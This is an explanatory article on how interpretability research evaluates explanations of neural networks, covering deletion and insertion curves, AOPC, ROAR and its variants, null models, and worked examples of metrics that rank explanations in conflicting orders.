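# How interpretability research settles disputes between competing evaluation metrics

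## What an interpretability claim is and why it is hard to score

Interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. A neural network is a very long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numbers used in those operations, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right, and no programmer writes down the rule that the network ends up following. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every weight, recompute every intermediate value (an activation) as precisely as they like and repeat any experiment exactly, yet still not know how the network does its task.

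In interpretability research, a metric is any procedure that gives a number or a pass/fail verdict to an explanation or to the method that produced it. Metrics are meant to tell good explanations from bad ones, but they often contradict one another. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) used three methods to explain the outputs of a small classifier of handwritten digits. They then scored the methods with two metrics, both meant to measure how closely an explanation follows the model's behaviour. The method called Gradient came first by one metric and last by the other, so a user who picked the top-scoring method would have made a different choice depending on the metric.

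### Four kinds of claim

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, scores how much each input feature (a pixel or a word) mattered to one output. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used such maps to show that an image classifier relied on an irrelevant cue to recognize some horses. The method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For some photographs of horses, most of the score fell on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. The team then edited pictures to test whether the tag affected the classification. Removing it considerably weakened the classification as "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed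 the classification from "car" to "horse".

A probe is a small classifier, or a regression for numerical properties, trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 39,585 place names through Meta's Llama-2 language models and fitted a linear regression from the activations to latitude and longitude. On places outside the training set, the probe for the largest model accounted for about 91% of the variation (an R² of 0.911). Gurnee and Tegmark warned that this result does not show that the model uses the information. They also noted that the model might only encode which country a place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. To test this, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training. Its error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and they took this as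 weak evidence that the model encodes where places are and not only which country they are in.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to 26 attention heads, components that move information between word positions, and sorted them into seven classes by function. Tests against the paper's own three criteria supported this explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

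The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most recent of these tools. It addresses polysemanticity, in which one neuron may react to several unrelated concepts, so that interpreting neurons one at a time can mislead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this as a major obstacle. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers name a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic reported a direction in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was activated by mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers set that direction to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A claim of this type has two parts, that the name fits the direction and that the direction is a real unit of the model's computation, and evidence for one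 is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### No correct answer to compare with

A classifier is easy to score because every test picture comes with a label, but explanations have no labels to check them against. Hedström and colleagues call the resulting problem the Challenge of Unverifiability. Since nobody can check the explanation a metric takes as input, nobody can check the score the metric gives it.

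Researchers have tried to get around this by building tasks with known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) generated images by fixed rules for this purpose, but the approach worked only with very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. Hedström and colleagues note the deeper problem that even if a dataset's designer plants the feature that ought to matter, the model may have solved the task some other way.

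Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that explains the parts of a circuit, and compared its answers with published human analyses of six tasks. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the human analyses. For example, earlier work had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

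Every metric is therefore a stand-in for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. For example, two programs can return the same sorted list using different procedures, so one would be a behaviourally faithful account of the other but would misdescribe how it works.

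A small invented example shows how two reasonable stand-ins can part ways. Suppose a model reads the film review "Good, never dull" and gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation names "good" as the important word and a rival names "dull". Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the named word is deleted, so a high value is better:

comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without the named words)

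Sufficiency is the fall when only the named word is left, so a low value is better:

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(named words alone)

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Good, never dull | 0.95 |
| never dull | 0.90 |
| Good, never | 0.75 |
| Good | 0.70 |
| dull | 0.10 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank "good" and "dull" in opposite orders, even though both are calculated correctly. Deleting "good" lowers the model's output by 0.05 and deleting "dull" lowers it by 0.20, so "dull" scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "good" lowers the output by 0.25 and keeping only "dull" lowers it by 0.85, so "good" scores better on sufficiency.

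Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two metrics, and between each of them and a third, infidelity, which measures how well the scores in an attribution map predict changes in the output. They use measurement theory to distinguish three possible sources of disagreement: people may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share the idea but differ over what an explanation means (for instance, that the model needs this word or that this word is enough), or they may agree on the quantity but measure it with different errors. After rewriting eight metrics in a common form, they attribute the disagreement to the second source. If they are right, better measurement can't settle the choice between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the user has to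 say what the explanation is for. Their argument covers only attribution maps and selected words or features, and whether it extends to circuits or SAE features is an open question.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An edge detector, a simple filter that draws the outlines in a photograph, can produce a picture that is plausible but not faithful. Tomsett and colleagues used one as a baseline because its pictures look much like the output of several attribution methods. The dog or the ship stands out, and a viewer would expect a sensible classifier to rely on that part of the image. But the filter doesn't use the classifier at all, so its picture contains no information about how the classifier reached its decision. The horse tag is the opposite case, since few people would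 have guessed that explanation, but the edited pictures supported it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject a popular indirect test, which measures whether people do their own task better when given explanations. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning. Faithfulness matters in practice because a judge given a persuasive but false explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge given only the prediction.

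### Reliability, validity and null models

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, because it gives the same answer when the measurement is repeated, but it is not valid, because it does not measure what it is said to measure. Tomsett and colleagues took this distinction from psychological testing. They argue that checking a metric's validity requires the correct explanation, but anyone can test its reliability, and a valid metric must be reliable. A reliability test can therefore count against a metric but does little to show that it is valid.

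One of their tests treats each image as a judge who ranks several explanation methods by their scores, and asks how far the judges agree. The statistic is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed between images and D_e the disagreement that chance alone would produce. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no better than random. A metric with a low α says little about which method will do best on the next image.

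Researchers can partly test a metric's validity by applying it where they know there is nothing to find. Such a case is called a null model, and a sound metric should give it a low score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for testing many locations at once, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, a Google language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations still correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a probe still predicted the sentiment to some extent.

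A statistical correction removes the stray correlations. It helps less when an effect is large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a random network. The paper also notes that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and no null model removes it.

The right null model depends on the claim. A network with random weights shows what a method finds without any training. To test the claim that Llama-2 contains a map of the world, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a stricter baseline of static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near which others. Probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of the same places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark had reported for Llama-2. The language model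 scored clearly higher, but word vectors alone achieved a good part of its score. Where Barenholtz could examine the difference, it lay mostly in putting places in the right country, which is close to the worry that Gurnee and Tegmark had raised themselves. The comparison covers only decoding and does not address evidence from interventions on the model.

### Three research communities

The researchers who argue about these metrics come from communities with different habits, and they have sometimes had to repeat the same objection. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount much of this history in *Mechanistic?*. Around 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image classification, and interpretability research mostly on saliency maps. Computer vision researchers typically compared explanation methods by altering pixels and observing the output. Researchers in natural language processing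 (NLP) had meanwhile built their own field around attention maps, probes and single neurons, with a dedicated workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020. They had learned from criticism to ask for baselines, after some probes appeared to extract more from random word representations than from trained ones.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. Olah has said that the term was meant to distinguish the research from work on saliency maps. Many of Olah's former colleagues at Google Brain deeply distrusted saliency maps, and one senior colleague had concluded that "all interpretability is bullshit". A new name might persuade such people to reconsider research that instead aimed to find the algorithms in a network's weights.

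In 2021 this group turned from images to language models, which NLP researchers were already studying. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers as a separate culture. Many came from outside the discipline, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication for fear that it would speed up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring five years of literature. The split is also visible in publication databases. For 2024, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 works in the Web of Science under "interpretable machine learning" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", though they note that the databases miss work posted on blogs.

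The boundaries have since blurred. Many NLP researchers now call their own work mechanistic, and gradient-based attribution, which the name was meant to exclude, has returned as a mechanistic tool. The mechanistic community's main contribution to the argument over metrics was a preference for intervening on a model's components. It also contributed the aim of making its explanations falsifiable, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi include in their definition of the field.

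### How a dispute over a metric can end

A dispute between metrics ends most clearly when one of them is refuted. Critics show that a metric is invalid by constructing an explanation that is certainly wrong but still scores well. Jacovi and Goldberg, for example, use random highlights to show that user performance is not a valid measure of faithfulness.

Researchers often keep using a metric, but only as a minimum check. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues for similar caution about sanity checks on saliency maps, because passing one does not establish that a method is valid in general, and even a failure may reflect a particular pairing of network and task.

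Researchers can repair some metrics. When critics showed that probes did well on random representations, other researchers added control comparisons and began to penalize complex probes. Other metrics turn out to measure something different from what people assumed, and probe accuracy is an example of this too. It shows what information the activations contain, not what the model uses, as many early readers had thought, so the existing results were still valid but supported a narrower claim.

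Finally, a metric can fall out of use without anyone refuting it, and heavy computation is one likely cause. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study because retraining takes a great deal of computing power and because ROAR cannot score an individual saliency map. Neither reason bears on whether ROAR's scores are correct.

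## 2015–2018: deletion curves replace judging heatmaps by eye

At first, researchers judged attribution maps mostly by eye, and a map seemed good if its bright pixels fell on the object in the picture. The pointing game formalized this by counting a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Both approaches measure plausibility, so they penalize a map that correctly shows a classifier recognizing a car by the road under it, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE*. Deletion curves don't rely on human judgment. The researcher removes the map's highest-ranked features and records how fast the model's output falls.

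### Pixel flipping

An early version appeared in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach and colleagues, 2015). The paper introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that later exposed the horse tag, and needed some way to check its maps. The test model was a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Pixels ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and flipping a pixel meant multiplying it by −1. The test went as follows:

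1. Compute the map for the digit's true class.
2. Flip the pixels one after another, starting with the highest score, and record the output for the true class.
3. Start again with the original digit, this time flipping the pixels with scores closest to zero first.

The output, averaged over 1,011 threes and 983 fours, fell sharply in the first run and very slowly in the second. Flipping the top pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Some of those pixels were in the blank gap on the left that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. A scoring scheme based on the digit's outline would have counted them as errors.

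Bach and colleagues offered the test as a starting point and saw its main weakness. Almost every pixel in these digits is black or white and so has an obvious opposite, but pixels in photographs do not. They noted that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

### Region perturbation and AOPC

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, beginning with the square that the map ranked highest. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original picture, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the picture after k replacements and f the model's score for the predicted class, the area over the perturbation curve is

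AOPC = average over all pictures of [ 1/(L + 1) × Σ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ], summed from k = 0 to L

where L is the number of replacements. Each term is the total fall in the score so far, so a map that finds the important regions early gets a large AOPC.

The experiment used 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets and made 100 replacements per picture, covering 15.7% of its area. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets. Some of the same researchers had invented LRP, but they pointed out that the test doesn't rely on LRP's rules. Maps based on gradients, which measure how the score reacts to tiny changes in each pixel, came last, and on the SUN397 dataset they did worse than a random order. The classifier had been trained on a different dataset, MIT Places, and on pictures from that dataset the gradient maps did clearly better than random, at least at first. Samek and colleagues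 suggested that gradients are unreliable for pictures unlike the training data.

AOPC removes the most relevant features first. A researcher can also remove the least relevant first, and the output should then stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. The online catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats these as tests of different properties. Removing the most relevant features first shows whether the model needs them, while removing the least relevant first shows whether the top features are enough on their own.

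### Deletion and insertion

RISE is an explanation method that masks a picture in thousands of random ways and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues also defined two metrics to compare it with rival methods.

Deletion starts from the original picture and sets pixels to zero (usually black), most relevant first, until nothing is left. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, again most relevant first. Each run gives a series of outputs h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, and the score is the area under the line that joins them:

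area = (1/n) × Σ ( hₖ₋₁ + hₖ )/2, summed from k = 1 to n

A good map has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Adding the most relevant features first produces the same curve, in reverse, as removing the least relevant first, provided both runs use the same replacement value.

RISE uses a blurred canvas for insertion but not for deletion, partly for practical reasons. If an oval patch of the picture is inserted on a plain canvas, the classifier may classify it as a balloon, and blurring the canvas makes such mistakes less likely. Blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

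On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the picture, had 0.122 and 0.694. Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of one layer, had 0.123 and 0.677, and a sliding grey window had 0.142 and 0.662. The two scores ranked the four methods in the same order on both ResNet50 and a second network, VGG16, so the 2018 results gave no sign that the scores might conflict.

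### A three-feature model where the scores conflict

Take a model with three features and the output

f = 0.6 × max(a, b) + 0.4 × c

Features a, b and c all start at 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. One heatmap ranks them a, c, b, and another ranks them c, a, b.

| Features removed or added | Deletion, order a, c, b | Insertion, order a, c, b | Deletion, order c, a, b | Insertion, order c, a, b |
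|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Area | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The area for the first column is (1/3) × (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.70, and the other areas are calculated the same way. The ordering c, a, b does better on deletion, where a lower area is better (0.57 versus 0.70), and a, c, b does better on insertion, where a higher area is better (0.70 versus 0.63).

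The two scores conflict because a and b are redundant. While b is present, removing a changes nothing, so a map that ranks a first gains nothing from its first deletion step. But when features are added from nothing, a alone brings the output to 0.6 and c alone only to 0.4, so it is better to add a first. Without the redundancy, the conflict disappears. With f = 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.4c, the order c, a, b is best on both scores, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a linear model that a ranking that is optimal for deletion is also optimal for insertion. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy. For example, either ear may be enough to identify a dog.

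### Distribution shift and the replacement value

The most common objection to these curves is distribution shift. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of pixels the model relied on or the unfamiliarity of the altered image, and there is no way to tell which from the curve. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) describe this as a major concern about every test that alters the input without changing the model, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. It also motivated the retraining test ROAR.

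Some researchers have argued that artificial images distort deletion less than insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) points out that the first few steps largely decide both scores, and that these steps stay close to the real picture in deletion but to an artificial one in insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) makes the same argument. It is reasonable, but both papers introduced explanation methods that did better on deletion. On insertion, RISE beat the Sobol method in all four comparisons, with the widest gap at 0.546 to 0.370.

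The choice of replacement value causes a related problem. Black, grey and blur are meant to represent missing information, but each is also a possible input, so setting the pixels of a black cat to black removes nothing. Samek and colleagues chose random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred picture as common reference points, and argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the one chosen. Many explanation methods have their own reference point, and Cai and colleagues warn that a metric with a different one can bias the evaluation.

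### Contradictory results

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found little conflict between deletion and insertion scores on small pictures of digits. On ImageNet, however, LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, had the best deletion area (0.014) but were near the bottom on insertion (0.28), where RISE led with 0.50.

The clearest reversal in rankings is in *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), which tested six methods on 5,000 small colour pictures, replacing pixels with the average colour in steps of 5% up to 45%. For an ordinarily trained network, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, came first on deletion and last on insertion, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. Grad-CAM was also the only method that did worse than a random ranking on deletion and the only one that did better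 on insertion. Its result deserves some caution because the team applied it to the network's first convolutional layer, while researchers normally use the last.

Nielsen and colleagues blamed the replaced pixels and concluded that neither score may be reliable. The contradiction alone is not enough to establish this, because redundancy can produce the same pattern without any distribution shift. In the three-feature model, the deletion and insertion areas both average 0.63 over all possible orders. The order a, c, b is therefore worse than random on deletion and better than random on insertion, like Grad-CAM, while c, a, b is the best order on deletion and exactly average on insertion. In real networks, redundancy and distribution shift are both present and these experiments do not separate them, so redundancy may not be the main cause.

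The shape of the map may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. *TimeREISE* (2022), which tested time-series classifiers, found that the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods suited insertion better.

Nielsen and colleagues proposed a metric that adds a small multiple of the heatmap to the picture several times, instead of removing parts of the picture, and measures how much accuracy falls. Plain gradients and a smoothed version of them scored best. But a gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most, so this metric favours gradient maps.

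### Optimizing explanations for the curves

Researchers kept using the curves despite these objections. The DFKI catalogue lists dozens of papers that relied on some version of them between 2015 and 2024. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the insertion score minus the deletion score. Subtraction produces a single winner but hides the conflict between the two scores. In the three-feature model, the order c, a, b gets 0.07 and a, c, b gets 0, even though a, c, b did better on insertion.

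Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, went a step further and trained a network to produce maps that score well. The classifier stays fixed. A second network reads the classifier's internal activations and outputs a score for every pixel. In each training step, the procedure draws a random number k, keeps the k top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. The loss is the negative of the classifier's probability for its original answer:

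loss = − f(picture with only the top k pixels kept)

Because k varies, the network has to rank all the pixels well, not just select one good subset. Selecting the top k is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient, so the method adds random noise to the scores before sorting them and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off.

The team trained this method, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. Its average insertion-minus-deletion score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.294 for plain gradients. It averaged 0.004 seconds per map, compared with 12.8 for RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues think this is because the network predicts each map in a single pass, without checking it against the classifier's output for that picture. Scores also depended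 very much on the replacement value. On the classifier ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, though it beat RISE and Integrated Gradients in both cases.

The paper also derives that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement. This identity does not hold for RISE's deletion area, because the paper's formula removes the least relevant features first and RISE removes the most relevant first. In the three-feature model, the order a, c, b has an insertion area of 0.70, so the identity would require a deletion area of 0.30, but RISE's definition gives 0.70. The two areas are therefore not interchangeable, and the training loss rewards maps whose top pixels are enough for the classifier without directly rewarding them when those pixels are necessary.

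Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimized the curves before, though others had come close. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searched for explanations that score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the text versions of these tests. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used beam search for this, which builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rankings. Even the version that needed the least computation clearly outscored LIME and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts the two metrics as the measure of an explanation's quality has no reason to use another explainer. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) instead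 trained the classifier so that its explanations would score better.

If faithfulness simply means a good area under the curve, as Møller and colleagues openly assume, then optimizing the area is the right thing to do. If the area is only a stand-in for faithfulness, training can widen the gap between them. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and Wang, who optimized the score and obtained removal sequences that changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer explained the model. The optimizer can exploit a classifier's odd reactions to partly erased pictures, and testing on new pictures does not rule this out, because the same reactions may occur there too.

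Ra-NEM is trained on three kinds of replacement for removed pixels, which makes it harder for the method to exploit the quirks of any one. The paper also reports measures that Ra-NEM was not trained to optimize. On ResNet50, removing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class after 16.8% of the picture was gone on average, compared with 24.2% for RISE. However, this is another removal test, and it fills the gaps with zeros, as the training did. Ra-NEM's maps were also the most stable under small changes to the input, and they changed when the researchers randomized the classifier's weights. These two results show that the maps are stable and depend on the classifier, but not whether the top pixels are those the classifier relies on in an intact picture or those it reacts to most strongly once the rest are gone.

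## 2018–2026: removing features and retraining the model

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove distribution shift from deletion tests by training a new model on the altered images, so that it would be familiar with missing pixels. They called this test ROAR and described it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

### How ROAR works

1. Train a classifier, and compute an attribution map for every picture in both the training set and the test set.
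2. In each picture, replace the top-ranked t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Do this for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with five training runs each time, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

Low accuracy counts in a map's favour because it means the new classifier needed the pixels the map had picked out.

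The main argument for retraining came from the random ranking. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and Hooker and colleagues wrote that the original network's collapse might have come from distribution shift. They were right to be cautious, because the retraining result does not show that the original network had ever learned to classify pictures from a tenth of their pixels.

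Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial task with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 had been removed. They count this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features share a noise term, and a least-squares model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help it subtract that noise from the other four. The original model did rely on them, so ROAR's result reflects which features carry information about the label more than which features the model used.

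### Most methods did worse than a random ranking

The full experiment covered ImageNet, the Food-101 dataset of dishes and the Birdsnap dataset of birds, and required 540 altered datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop each compute a single map. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. The other methods combine 15 maps, each computed after adding random noise to the picture. SmoothGrad averages the maps, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

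The table gives the retrained network's accuracy (in %) after 90% of the pixels are removed. The last three rows use plain gradients as the underlying map.

| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backprop | 75.69 | 59.76 |
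| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 |

All three single-map methods did worse than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse still. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the Food-101 network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy after removal was 66.75% with the gradient ranking, 63.53% with the random ranking and 10.41% with VarGrad.

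In Hooker and colleagues' results, Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed, although they write that the single-map methods, including Guided Backprop, did worse than random at every removal level.

The team could not fully explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well. Squaring a single map, without any averaging, made each method slightly better than random. Squaring changes how pixels are ranked only by ignoring the sign of their scores, so pixels with large negative scores evidently mattered too. But this did not account for the much larger gains from squaring and averaging together. They also noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture.

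### What the data contain and what the model used

ROAR tests a different model from the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a label is heads or tails, feature a always equals the label, feature b is an exact copy of a, and feature c is an unrelated coin toss. The trained model outputs a.

| Features removed | Accuracy of original model | Accuracy of retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
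| a | 50% | 100% |
| b | 100% | 100% |
| a and b | 50% | 50% |
| a and c | 50% | 100% |

Once a is removed, the retrained model predicts the label from b, so a appears unimportant even though it is the only feature the original model used. ROAR gives the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c the same score, although the second puts an unused feature first. The ranking a, c, b is faithful to the original model, which ignores both b and c, but it scores worse than the other two. In this example, a deletion test without retraining correctly identifies a as the feature the model uses.

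A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, raised this objection before publication. The reviewer imagined a classifier of handwritten digits that uses only a giveaway mark in the corner. A faithful map would highlight the mark, but once the mark was removed, the retrained classifier would use the digit instead, and ROAR would give the map a low score. The map that exposed the horse tag could also score poorly, since a network trained on pictures without the tag can still recognize a horse by its body.

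Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of the problem, arguing that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well. If accuracy does not fall, the remaining pixels may carry the same information, and testing several removal levels should reveal a sudden drop once the last copy is gone. In the example, such a drop would show that a and b matter jointly, but not which of them the model uses. Hooker and colleagues also conceded that ROAR can mislead for models that ignore some of their inputs, such as a decision tree with a single question, unless the researcher recomputes the ranking after each retraining. In their view, deep networks do not have this problem because every input can contribute to the output. Cai and colleagues dispute this because ordinary training does not guarantee that a network will use every informative feature.

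Other researchers have accepted the objection and narrowed what they take ROAR to measure. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their benchmark because it assesses whether a method finds informative features in the data, while the methods they were comparing are meant to explain a particular model. The DFKI catalogue describes ROAR as measuring the average informativeness of the features a method selects. A researcher choosing which measurements to collect may want to know this, but it is different from the method's faithfulness to a model.

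### Were the gradient maps really that bad?

Even a useless map should do no worse than a random one. Cai and colleagues trace the worse-than-random result to negative scores. Suppose stripes appear in 30 pictures of cats and 70 pictures of tigers. Stripes are evidence for "tiger", so they get a high score in the tiger pictures and a negative score in the cat pictures. Removing the highest scores first erases the stripes from the tigers and leaves them on the cats. A striped animal was a cat 30% of the time before the removal, but is always a cat afterwards. The removal has therefore created a new clue to the label, which the retrained network learns to use.

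The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, as squaring did in the original experiment. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain. Hooker and colleagues had tried this but found that it separated the methods poorly. Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only the network's final layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, the result also depends more on the model that the map explains.

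On three small image datasets, the ordinary ROAR test again ranked every method below random, and Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. With the tests that keep the top pixels, Integrated Gradients always came first. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests, because theory leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the test was partly supposed to settle whether the theory identifies faithful explanations. On a larger network, the image transformer SwinT, Integrated Gradients did no better than random even under the new tests.

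There is better evidence that plain gradients deserved their poor score. At NeurIPS in 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, presented a variant called DiffROAR, which trains one network on only the top-ranked k% of pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked k%:

DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% kept − accuracy with the bottom k% kept

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, gradients scored below zero whenever k was under 40%, meaning that the pixels they ranked lowest were more useful than those they ranked highest. Gradients mostly scored above zero for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors.

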